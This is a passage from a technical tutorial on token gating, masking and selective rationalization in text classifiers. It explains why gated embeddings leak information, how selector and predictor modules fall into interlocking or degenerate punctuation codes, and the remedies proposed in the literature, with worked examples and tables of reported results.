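| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.80 → 93.50 | 90.20 → 91.20 | 95.10 → 96.40 |

VMASK scored higher on the test data in all 21 comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. Many of the gains are too small to be strong evidence on their own. TREC has 500 test questions, so BERT's gain on it amounts to three more correct answers. The largest gain was 2.6 points, for the CNN on five-class SST, but its validation score fell slightly, from 45.09 to 44.78. VMASK did better in the other 20 validation comparisons, so a small real benefit is likely, although some of the gain could come from tuning VMASK's extra setting. Every test used in-domain data, so the results don't show whether the gates help on unfamiliar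 text.

Multiplying embeddings by learned scores isn't enough to produce these gains. When Chen and Ji trained the model with only the classification loss, without random masks or a penalty, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 71.75%. If every score had stayed at 1, the model would have matched the ordinary classifier, so the drop probably came from how the model computed or learned its scores.

Some evidence suggests that VMASK shifts weight away from spurious tokens. Chen and Ji added up LIME's scores over many IMDB reviews to find each model's most influential words. The ordinary CNN's top three were "excellent", "performances" and "brilliant", and with VMASK they were "excellent", "fine" and "favorite". BERT's top three changed from "live", "butcher" and "thrilling" to "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding". These results are encouraging, but they cover only three words per model.

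### Why a weakened embedding is still readable

Suppose the embedding of "performances" is (3, 1, −2, −2) and its gate is 0.1. The classifier receives (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2), and dividing by 0.1 recovers the original. The scaled embedding can identify the word even without the gate's value, because the ratios between the numbers are unchanged and few if any other words will have an embedding with those ratios.

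Later layers can also learn to compensate for a small gate value. In the toy classifier from the opening section, "performances" contributed +2 to the score, and a gate of 0.1 cut this to +0.2. If the gate and the classifier train together, the classifier can learn a weight ten times larger, which brings the contribution back to +2. Penalties on large weights discourage this but do not rule it out.

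In a transformer, the network may undo the gate without learning anything, because of a standard step called layer normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. In a transformer, it takes each token's vector x, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + δᵢ

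The network learns γ and δ. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The original definition has no such constant, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) reports that all known implementations add one. Without it, multiplying x by g multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by g, and the two cancel:

LN(g·e) = LN(e) for every g above 0

Ba and colleagues note in their analysis that rescaling a single input leaves the output unchanged. The next table shows the calculation for the embedding above, with γ = 1, δ = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

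| Gate | First entry before normalisation | Vector after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1.414, 0.471, −0.943, −0.943) |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | (1.414, 0.471, −0.943, −0.943) |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | (1.279, 0.426, −0.853, −0.853) |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | (0.293, 0.098, −0.196, −0.196) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

A gate of 0.1 changes nothing to three decimal places, and a gate of 0.001 still lets 90% through.

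The constant ε matters at larger gate values when embeddings are small. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the length of an ordinary token's embedding at about 1 in the open language models they examined. Many such models use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. If an embedding of length 1 has 4,096 entries, a typical entry has magnitude 1/64. After normalization, a token gated at 0.1 keeps 84% of its ungated size when ε is 10⁻⁶, and 45% when ε is 10⁻⁵.

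### Where the gate sits

BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding, then normalises the sum. Normalisation cancels a gate on the sum, as in the table, but a gate on the word embedding alone still has an effect because it changes the proportions of word and position in the sum.

For example, if the position embedding is (0, 0, 2, −2), the sum without a gate is (3, 1, 0, −4), which normalises to (1.18, 0.39, 0, −1.57). With a gate of 0.1 on the word, the sum is (0.3, 0.1, 1.8, −2.2), which normalises to (0.21, 0.07, 1.26, −1.54). The first two entries come only from the word, and after normalisation the gate shrinks them by a factor of 5.6 instead of 10. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, so the word remains identifiable.

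In many recent transformers, each layer begins with normalisation and ends by adding its input back to its output through a residual connection. If the gate comes just before such a layer, normalisation restores the weakened word to nearly full strength before attention passes it to the other tokens, and only the copy carried by the residual connection stays small. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), attention layers with normalisation and no residual connections also became insensitive to scale easily, while residual connections restored some sensitivity. The full transformer then learned to compensate by making its attention outputs larger than the residual copies.

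Liu and colleagues found that a transformer restores a near-zero embedding to normal size within one layer if other tokens come before it, because attention adds information from those tokens. The vector at the weakened token's position then consists mostly of context.

### What does remove a token: zeros and noise

A gate of exactly 0 turns every word into the same vector, so later layers can't recover the word from it. The stretched and clipped distributions in the previous section produce such zeros. To hide the word from the classifier completely, the zero must also block every route from the token to the output.

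Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, tested this on a classifier of lung nodules in CT scans whose tokens are image patches. Their network used Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, and a patch could influence its output through five routes. When the gate closed all the routes that their proof requires it to close, changing the closed patches moved the outputs by exactly 0 in all 15 trained models. When it left one of those routes open, the largest change in the model's raw scores was between 4.1 and 6.7. Closing the route that researchers usually describe as Mamba's selection mechanism was neither necessary nor sufficient to block the patches' influence.

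The guarantee holds only while the mask stays fixed. In an earlier version of the model, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air and ran the gate again, and it reopened all of them. A gate must process a token before closing it, so the pattern of zeros can itself carry information about the hidden tokens.

Random noise offers a gradual way to remove information. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, proposed it for image classifiers. Applied to an embedding, their formula is

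z = λe + (1 − λ)n

where n is random noise with the same mean and variance as the values it replaces. Dividing by λ no longer recovers e, because the noise is unknown. If the entries of e and n have a variance of 1 and the noise in each entry is independent, one entry of z conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²) bits about e. That is 0.5 bits at λ = 0.5 and 0.009 bits at λ = 0.1. Over the 768 entries of a BERT embedding, even λ = 0.1 allows up to 7 bits, while identifying one of 30,000 equally likely tokens takes about 15. Heavy noise can therefore still leave a hint of the word, but later layers cannot amplify the hint into certainty.

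Schulz and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the information each region passes on. If the bound is zero, the network doesn't need that region for its prediction, although it may still use it when there is no noise. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the method inside a transformer and adds up the scores for each token. Chen and Ji trained whole classifiers with this kind of noise. BERT stayed within about half a point of its ordinary accuracy on all seven datasets, but the CNN lost 4.9 points on five-class SST and the LSTM lost 5.0 on TREC.

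### Fitting a mask to one text

Instead of training a gate for all texts, it is possible to take a finished classifier and search for the best mask for one text. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, call their version MaRC. It gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and replaces the word's embedding with

λe + (1 − λ)b

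where b is the embedding of the padding token, which models learn to ignore because it only fills short texts up to a standard length. A second, complementary text swaps λ and 1 − λ, so it hides what the first one shows. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, and the classifier stays fixed. The quantity to minimise is

−log p(class | kept text) + log p(class | complement) + α₁ (average λ)² − α₂ (average log σ)

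The first two terms favour a mask that keeps all the evidence for the class and leaves none in the complement. The third keeps the mask small. The last favours whole phrases through σ, which sets how far each word's weight spreads to its neighbours, as in the self-training classifier from the previous section.

A blend with λ = 0.3 still contains the word. This is less of a problem here than in a jointly trained model, because the fixed classifier cannot learn to compensate. But it may respond unpredictably to partly masked words, which it was not trained on, so at every step MaRC adds random noise to both texts and sets some mask values to exactly 0 or 1.

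Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT classifier for the Movie Reviews dataset. MaRC matched human rationales best, with a token F1 of 0.473, against 0.436 for LIME and 0.432 for deleting spans of words and measuring the effect. Its F1 fell to 0.454 without the noise and random values, and to 0.396 without the complementary text. MaRC did less well on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the chosen words are removed. It scored 0.518, against 0.728 for Shapley value sampling, which adds words back in random order and records how the output changes. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling closely resembles the comprehensiveness test itself.

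Each text needs hundreds of passes through the classifier, which takes two to three minutes with BERT.

### Training a network to write the masks

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, spread the cost by training a second network, the explainer, to produce masks for a fixed classifier. The explainer gives every token a value between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the classifier's embeddings by these values. Its loss has four parts:

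- The classifier should still predict the right class from the masked input.
- With the inverted mask, its probabilities should be as close to uniform as possible.
- The mask should cover neither too much nor too little of the input.
- Neighbouring tokens should have similar values.

The method requires the classifier to give roughly uniform probabilities for a fully masked input, since an empty text is no evidence for any class. A transformer that classifies by mean pooling, which averages the output vectors of all positions, did not meet this requirement, because a position with a zeroed embedding still adds an output vector to the average. Berman and colleagues therefore applied the mask a second time, to the output vectors just before averaging. Classifiers that use only the output of a single summary token do not need this step. The second masking comes after the transformer's layers,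 so they cannot undo it, but it does not remove information that other positions have already received from a masked token through attention.

The only test used DNA sequences, with each token standing for six letters. The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies, on two of the classification tasks.

| Input | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55 classes) |
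|---|---|---|
| No mask | 99.05% | 97.39% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% |

The soft mask barely affects accuracy, but its average value is 0.73 and its low values do not quite reach zero. Rounding the mask lowers performance at the superkingdom level by 22 points, so the classifier was probably getting useful information from tokens that the mask appeared to hide. Rounding also raises partly open tokens to full strength and creates abrupt gaps, so this leakage may not account for the whole drop. Once trained, the explainer took 20 minutes to process 103,638 sequences, whereas LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each classification level.

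### Gates compared with attention

Attention also gives tokens different weights, but its softmax makes the weights sum to one. If neither token in a two-token text is useful, both gates can fall to 0.01, but two equally low attention scores still give each token a weight of 0.5.

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) studied this limit in language models with 10 million to 350 million parameters. One variant added an empty slot to attention, so that the model did not have to select any content. The share of attention going to this slot grew from 12% in the smallest model to 54% in the largest, which suggests that there is often nothing useful to select.

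Wang also placed gates on the vectors that attention averages, and proved that such a gate both changes the relative attention weights and scales the output. Suppose attention gives two tokens 0.5 each and their gates are 1 and 0.1. The result is the same as attention weights of 0.91 and 0.09, with the whole output scaled by 0.55. When Wang mixed vectors from unrelated texts into the weakest quarter of these inputs, the loss of a 124-million-parameter model rose by 0.110 without a learned gate and by 0.029 with one. This shows some protection against corrupted internal vectors, but the experiment did not test distracting sentences in the text.

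### What attention learns to select

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, worked out which tokens attention comes to favour in a very simple classifier. It has one attention layer, a trainable vector p that determines each token's attention weight, and a fixed vector v that turns embeddings into a score. For each token s they define

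α = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / total number of tokens

They prove that one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the token's embedding to approximately

new embedding = old embedding + (η/2) α v

In the opening section's four training reviews, "performances" occurs three times and "excellent" once, all in positive reviews. The first training step therefore pushes "performances" towards the positive label three times as hard as it pushes "excellent".

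The main theorem covers training that then continues on p alone. It assumes that every text contains exactly one token that appears only with that text's label, and that α is zero for all other tokens. If the direction of p settles, attention selects all of these label-specific tokens, but proving that it selects nothing else requires a further condition. The proof also requires extremely wide embeddings. The stated bound exceeds 10⁶⁶ entries even for four reviews of five words each.

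Experiments suggest the pattern holds far outside these conditions. When Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on IMDB and Yelp reviews, tokens that occurred more unevenly across positive and negative reviews tended to get more attention. A two-layer model with layer normalisation and a residual connection behaved similarly. The theory covers only how often tokens occur with each label, so it doesn't describe how a model handles combinations such as "not good".

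In this theory, a token is "irrelevant" when α = 0, so "performances" counts as important. The theorem helps explain why training finds words that predict the label, but it gives no reason to expect training to prefer words that bear on the task. A gate trained on the same labels has the same limitation.

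## Why do selector and predictor settle on the wrong tokens?

A selector that learns only from class labels can settle on meaningless tokens even when the training data contain no spurious ones. Its feedback comes from a predictor that is still learning, and the predictor learns only from the tokens the selector passes on. This loop can fail in two ways. In interlocking, the predictor adapts to a poor early selection. That selection then gives the lowest error, so the selector keeps making it. In degeneration, the selector infers the label from the full text and encodes it in its choice of tokens, which can be as uninformative as a full stop.

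Interlocking and degeneration need different remedies. An interlocked model would have a lower loss if it selected better tokens, but training never reaches them. A degenerate model already has a very low loss, so a better optimiser would not help and might make the selector and predictor settle on their code sooner.

### An early choice that training cannot undo

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text with two sentences, A and B, where A is more informative and the selector keeps only one. The loss depends on which sentence the selector keeps and which one the predictor has learned to read.

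| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

The lowest loss is 1, when the selector keeps sentence A and the predictor fits A. If a badly initialised selector keeps B instead, and the predictor fits B, the loss is 2. The loss then rises to 10 if only the selector switches to A, and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither module can lower the loss by switching alone, so both stay with the worse sentence.

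Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities once the predictor has adapted to them as well as it can. Let π be the probability that the selector keeps sentence A rather than B. The expected loss is π + 20(1 − π) for a predictor fitted to A and 10π + 2(1 − π) for one fitted to B. The lower of the two is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent that starts below 2/3 therefore ends at B, the worse sentence.

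The loss has a hill because each predictor in the example predicts well from only one sentence. A predictor that did well with both would have a loss of π + 2(1 − π), which falls steadily as the selector moves towards A. Interlocking therefore depends on the predictor predicting poorly from tokens it rarely receives, and several remedies address this weakness.

Yu and colleagues tested how severe the problem can get by inducing it in beer reviews. They pretrained a predictor on the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs, then trained it jointly with a new selector. The first sentence usually describes the beer's look, and it contained the annotated rationale for smell in only 0.5% of test reviews and for palate in 0.2%. After 20 epochs of pretraining, the design of Lei and colleagues (which later papers call RNP) selected the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews when predicting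 smell. Its overlap F1 with the human rationales was 11.0, compared with 61.5 after 10 epochs. For palate, also after 20 epochs, it selected the first sentence in every review, and its overlap F1 was 0.6.

Accuracy on palate was still 75.6%, because a beer that looks good usually gets a good palate rating too. Someone who checked only the accuracy would have thought the classifier was mediocre and missed that the selector chose the wrong sentence every time.

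A milder version of this problem appeared without any head start when RNP was trained on smell or palate. For the first seven epochs, it selected sentences about the drinker's overall impression in more than 20% of reviews.

### A full stop that means "positive"

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier described degeneration. One of its examples is a selector that keeps "." in positive texts and "," in negative ones. The table applies this code to two invented reviews.

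| Review | Label | Kept token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely thick head , rich caramel aroma . | positive | . | positive |
| thin head , smells of stale cereal . | negative | , | negative |

Both reviews contain both marks, so the presence of either mark is no evidence about the beer. The selector processes the whole review, infers the sentiment from words such as "lovely" and "stale", and keeps only "." if the review is positive or "," if it is negative. Once the predictor learns this code, it is right whenever the selector is, even though it receives no sentiment words.

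The usual penalties favour this code. In the earlier example "pours a gorgeous ruby red", keeping "gorgeous ruby" gave a loss of 0.07, of which 0.01 was prediction error. If the sentence ended in a full stop, keeping only the full stop would give a loss of 0.03, with 0.01 for one token, 0.02 for one switch and nothing for prediction error. The code doesn't need punctuation, since a selector could instead keep the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one.

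*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the problem. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalises every kept feature, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor keeps at most one feature per input, because the choice of feature can encode the class. The paper reports almost exactly this result for L2X, an existing joint method, on images of handwritten digits. L2X kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a model that received the whole image.

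The same proof technique shows that a selector can leave out an input it used to choose the others. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, that input is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin value and keep only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the rationale omits a value that mattered for every patient.

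The evidence for codes is less clear in text. When Yu and colleagues trained RNP on sentences about a beer's look, it tended to keep colour words. From one positive description it kept "dark-brown/black color" and dropped "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these descriptions start with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for the full text, so whatever the two modules had learned did not generalise well. But colours can also be informative about a beer, and Yu and colleagues call the pattern a clue.

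Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they gave the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the full-text model's 87.6%, but rationale precision fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. On reviews that discussed only appearance, a separate classifier trained on the discarded words reached 85.8% accuracy. The selector had left out most of the evidence for the label, but the predictor still got the label right.

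### How a neutral token becomes predictive

Punctuation is unrelated to the label in the original reviews. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code starts because the selector itself creates a correlation between the two.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both "." and ",". The probability that a review is positive, given that it contains ".", is 0.5. But the predictor receives only what the selector kept, so it learns the probability that a review is positive, given that the selector kept ".". If a half-trained selector happens to keep "." in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones, and "," in the rest, that probability is 0.6.

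Training then makes the imbalance worse. A predictor that has learned these proportions gives the positive label a probability of 0.6 for "." and 0.4 for ",". In a positive review, keeping "." gives a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51, and keeping "," gives a loss of −log 0.4 = 0.92. The gradient therefore pushes the selector towards "." in positive reviews and towards "," in negative ones. The number of positive reviews where the selector keeps "." rises from 60 to 70 and then 90, and the predictor becomes more confident when it predicts the label from the punctuation mark.

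The mark and the label are statistically independent in the data but dependent when conditioned on the selector, because training used both to set the selector's parameters. Cleaning the dataset would not prevent this dependence.

An odd result led Liu and colleagues to the argument. They trained a selector on the length and continuity penalties alone, so it selected an arbitrary 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments classified the smell ratings of its training reviews with about 95% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on full texts. Yet the full-text model scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they seemed to contain little sentiment. The fragment-trained predictor also did poorly on validation reviews.

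This shows that a predictor can reach a low training error on almost anything, so a selector that learns from that error can settle on the wrong tokens. It is weaker evidence that the two modules develop a code between them, because the selector in this experiment never learned from labels, and ordinary memorisation would also produce high training accuracy and poor validation accuracy. The 58% may understate how much information the fragments contain, since the full-text model was not trained on fragments. In the 2019 experiments of Yu and colleagues, a classifier trained on a random 10% of each review reached 65.7% on look ratings.

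### Keeping the predictor from settling too early

One way to prevent interlocking is to have the predictor learn something about every sentence. Yu and colleagues' 2021 method, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this soft predictor's loss, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the predictor that takes hard selections remains.

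A2R raised overlap F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate. It made no difference on look, where RNP had shown no sign of interlocking. When the predictor was first trained for 20 epochs on the first sentence, A2R reached 46.3 on smell, compared with 11.0 for RNP, but on palate it failed as completely as RNP. Soft weighting alone also failed on palate. Yu and colleagues suspect that the overtrained predictor no longer passed back a usable gradient.

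A simpler approach is to slow the predictor down. In the *FR* experiments with RNP, the rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slower predictor has less time to fit a poor selection before the selection changes. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a method called DR and connects it to Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how sharply a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. This limit makes it harder for the predictor to give opposite labels to tokens with similar embeddings, as "." and "," might have, although it doesn't rule out the use of tokens as a code for the label.

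Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, drop joint gradient descent entirely. Their method, GenSPP, searches over selectors with a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a population of selectors with random parameters.
2. Freeze each selector and train a new predictor from scratch on its selections.
3. Score each pair on classification loss and on the length and continuity of its rationales.
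4. Combine the parameters of selectors that scored well, add random noise, and repeat.

GenSPP fits a new predictor to each selector's choice. In the two-sentence example, it would therefore compare a loss of 1 for A with a loss of 2 for B and choose A. This removes interlocking, but degeneration is still possible because a new predictor can learn a punctuation code as easily as an old one.

Some results suggest that selectors may use such codes. In one test, random 20-character strings were labelled by which of three patterns they contained ("aba", "baa" or "abc"). Ruggeri and Signorelli designed the strings so that identifying the class requires all three characters of the pattern. GenSPP kept only 2.3 characters on average but reached a classification F1 of 99.0. A selector that has processed the whole string can achieve this by keeping a different pair of characters for each class. GenSPP's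 overlap F1 with the true patterns was 76.0, compared with 65.7 for the best competitor.

The other test used HateXplain, a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech. GenSPP reached an overlap F1 of 42.6, against 36.2 for the best competitor and 31.2 for FR, but its classification F1 was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9 and 72.1. It learned to select no tokens from posts that were not hateful. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as a strength, and an absence of hateful words is a sensible reason to call a post harmless. However, the predictor can then identify these posts from the empty rationale alone, without using any of their words.

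The search took 78 minutes per run on HateXplain posts of at most 30 tokens, while competing methods took about 4 minutes.

### Keeping the label out of the selection

A punctuation code leaves the real evidence in the discarded text, where a complement predictor like the one described earlier can find it. In the 2019 method of Yu and colleagues, the selector therefore pays an extra penalty of

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

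where L is the predictor's loss, Lᶜ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the gap that the two losses should have. With h = 0.5, L = 0.1 and Lᶜ = 0.2, the discarded text is nearly as informative as the rationale, and the penalty is 0.4. If the discarded text is useless for a two-class task, Lᶜ is about 0.69 and the penalty is zero.

The complement predictor helped most where degeneration was worst. For the selector that received a predicted label, precision at 10% of the words rose from 68.4% to 85.7%, and recall at 20% rose from 59.6% to 79.4%. Accuracy fell by less than a point in both cases. For ordinary RNP, recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2% and precision hardly changed. In a small study, two people tried to guess the rating from the discarded words. They gave up on 54% of the reviews when the selector had both the predicted label and the complement predictor, compared with 43.5%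 for RNP.

FR builds the constraint into the network by making the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part that turns tokens into context-dependent vectors. Only their final layers differ. Because the encoder must also process full reviews for the selector, it can't specialise in odd fragments. *FR* includes a proof that, in a model that fits the data perfectly, any two rationales made only of uninformative tokens lead to the same prediction, so "." and "," could not signal different labels. Real models don't fit the data perfectly, so the proof is a reason to expect only some protection.

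To test the protection, the FR experiments first trained the selector to reveal the class by keeping a review's first token for one class and dropping it for the other. Once the selector did this correctly for about 75% of reviews, joint training on palate began. RNP ended with higher accuracy than FR (87.6% versus 84.8%), but its rationales were useless, with an overlap F1 of 8.8 versus 51.0 for FR.

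FR was much less robust when Ruggeri and Signorelli planted a similar code in HateXplain. Its overlap F1 dropped from 31.2 to 7.2, while GenSPP's stayed at 42.8. GenSPP had an easier start, because only one selector in its population carried the code. When every selector began as a noisy copy of the coded one, GenSPP's classification F1 after 100 generations was 66.4, compared with 67.0 with a single coded selector.

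A2I, the method in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, finds and removes codes during training. It adds an attacker, a second selector trained to pick tokens from each text that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that "." means positive, the attacker can pick "." from a negative review and get a positive prediction. Training alternates between this attack and a correction step, in which the predictor is trained to give equal probabilities to all classes on the tokens the attacker picked.

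An obvious worry is that the attacker will pick real sentiment words, since a positive review can contain a complaint. A small calculation shows why this does limited damage. Let *a* be the share of positive reviews in which the selector keeps a token, and *b* the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks it. If both kinds of training example have equal weight, the predictor's best probability of "positive" for that token is

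(a + b/2) / (a + b)

Every review contains a full stop, so *a* and *b* can both be 1, which gives a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.29. If "gorgeous" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, its probability is 0.96 and its loss is 0.04, so the selector now does better with "gorgeous". Once the selector stops keeping ".", the predictor is trained on "." only through the attacker's examples, and its probability falls to 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that a real positive word keeps a probability of at least 0.75 as long as it is no rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones.

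An attacker trained alongside ordinary RNP, with no correction to the predictor, succeeded very often on beer reviews, though some of those successes may have used real complaints instead of meaningless tokens. With the correction, the success rate fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Accuracy rose on all three beer aspects when 20% of the text was kept, so the predictor was still responding to sentiment.

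### A predictor that the selector cannot influence

Jethani and colleagues separate the two modules more strictly. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains on random subsets of the input that keep each feature with 50% probability. The selector then learns which features give this predictor the lowest loss, but its choices never affect the predictor's training. Random subsets keep "." equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the predictor can't learn a code. The predictor also trains on every part of the input, which removes the main condition for interlocking.

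EVAL-X uses the same idea to test for codes in other methods. It trains a separate evaluator on random subsets of the features and measures how accurately that evaluator predicts the label from the features a selector kept. If the original predictor does much better than the evaluator, the selection probably carries information that the features themselves do not. The table gives the results on handwritten digits. INVASE is another joint method, and BASE-X is a control that follows the REAL-X training procedure except that it is trained jointly.

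| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing, so the pixel L2X kept gave almost no evidence about the digit. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29.

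All of these experiments used synthetic data or images. Text may be harder, because keeping each word of a 145-word review with 50% probability nearly always leaves between 60 and 85 words. The predictor would then get almost no training on rationales of 15 or 30 words.

EVAL-X can also miss codes in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes rationales for film reviews built only from a classifier's predicted label and statistics on how strongly each token goes with each label, so they reflect nothing about how the classifier reached its prediction. With only ten tokens per review, the EVAL-X evaluator scored 83.7%, which was above the threshold, so the code went undetected. Words that typically occur with a label are good evidence for it, so an evaluator's score can't reveal that they were chosen after the label was predicted.

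A rationale that predicts the label better than the full text is another warning sign. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports this for explanation methods that used the true label when choosing features. Part of a text cannot contain more evidence than the whole, so the extra accuracy must come from the choice of features or from errors in the scoring model. The errors measured in that study were too small to explain the difference.

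### Comparing the remedies

None of these studies tests all the remedies together. The next table gives overlap F1 for the smell aspect of beer reviews, which most of the comparisons include. A dash means the study did not report that combination.

| Study | Text kept | RNP | Complement predictor | A2R | FR | RNP + A2I | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (2021) | one sentence | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | – | – | – |
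| *FR* | 15% | 58.1 | – | 63.2 | 73.4 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 10% | 63.7 | – | – | 64.2 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 20% | 49.8 | – | – | 69.4 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Liu and colleagues (2025), with BERT | 10% | 27.6 | – | 29.8 | 34.8 | – | 40.5 |

The complement predictor did less well in the 2021 comparison than in its original study. It beat RNP by less than a point on smell, lost to it on look and palate, and gained 3.9 points on film reviews. FR's advantage over RNP ranges from half a point when the models keep 10% of the text to almost 20 points when they keep 20%. A2I raised overlap in all 24 comparisons with recurrent networks on beer and hotel reviews, by between 0.2 and 13.6 points. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for the text experiments, so the small gains are weak evidence on their own, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 24 differences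 were positive.

RNP's baseline score also varies between studies. On palate, it was 51.0 in the 2021 study and 65.5 in the FR experiments, a bigger difference than most of the claimed improvements. This may be partly because the earlier model selected whole sentences and the later one selected words. Comparing scores across studies also weakens FR's results after the 20-epoch head start. FR scored 52.9 on palate, compared with 0.6 for both RNP and A2R, but the RNP and A2R scores came from the 2021 study rather than new runs.

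The problem is worse with pretrained language models. With BERT, overlap was roughly half that of recurrent networks, even for FR with A2I. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) give two reasons to expect this: pretraining can leave both modules with the same biases, and powerful modules are better able to develop a shared code.

GenSPP has been compared with FR but not with A2I, and the main comparisons for A2I and GenSPP leave out DR. REAL-X has no text results to compare with the others. Ruggeri and Signorelli avoided the beer and hotel reviews because they found that texts leaked between the training and test sets, that the test sets had only 200 to 800 examples, and that each text had rationales from just one annotator.

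## Can a selector tell relevant words from merely predictive ones?

A selector trained on class labels keeps the tokens that help the predictor most, and a spurious token can help more than a relevant one. The remedies in the previous section help training escape a bad early choice, or stop the selector from creating its own correlations, which Liu and colleagues showed can happen even in clean data. They don't address correlations already in the data, where the selection with the lowest loss can be the wrong one.

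### When the palate predicts the smell rating

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a beer review with a positive smell rating. The correct rationale is the sentence about earthy aromas, grass and lemon peel. The closing verdict and the sentence about palate are also favourable, and either would predict the smell rating well because ratings for smell, palate and overall quality are correlated.

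Lei and colleagues filtered out the most correlated reviews by fitting a linear regression for each aspect that predicted its rating from the other four, then keeping the reviews with the largest prediction errors. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score, 79.1% in the full data, stayed above 50% after filtering.

This example shows what happens without a filter. Suppose 800 reviews each contain one phrase about smell and one about palate, each either favourable or unfavourable. The label is the smell rating, positive or negative. The proportions come from an example in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), with the features renamed.

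| | Palate phrase agrees with label | Palate phrase disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Smell phrase agrees with label | 510 | 90 |
| Smell phrase disagrees | 170 | 30 |

The smell phrase agrees with the label in 600 reviews (75%) and the palate phrase in 680 (85%). A selector that can keep only one phrase will therefore keep the palate phrase. More reviews would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

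Now suppose the data file has a single column headed "rating", and nobody recorded which aspect it rates. The palate phrase is spurious if the column rates smell, and the smell phrase is spurious if it rates palate. All 800 reviews are consistent with both cases, so a selector that has only the texts and labels can't tell which is true. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever process produced a set of inputs and labels, a different process with different relevant features could have produced the same distribution.

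We can distinguish the two cases if the reviews cover two breweries, 400 reviews each, and the file records which brewery each review is about. The table shows how often each phrase agrees with the label.

| What the column rates | Phrase | Brewery A | Brewery B | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Smell | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Smell | Palate | 80% | 90% | 85% |
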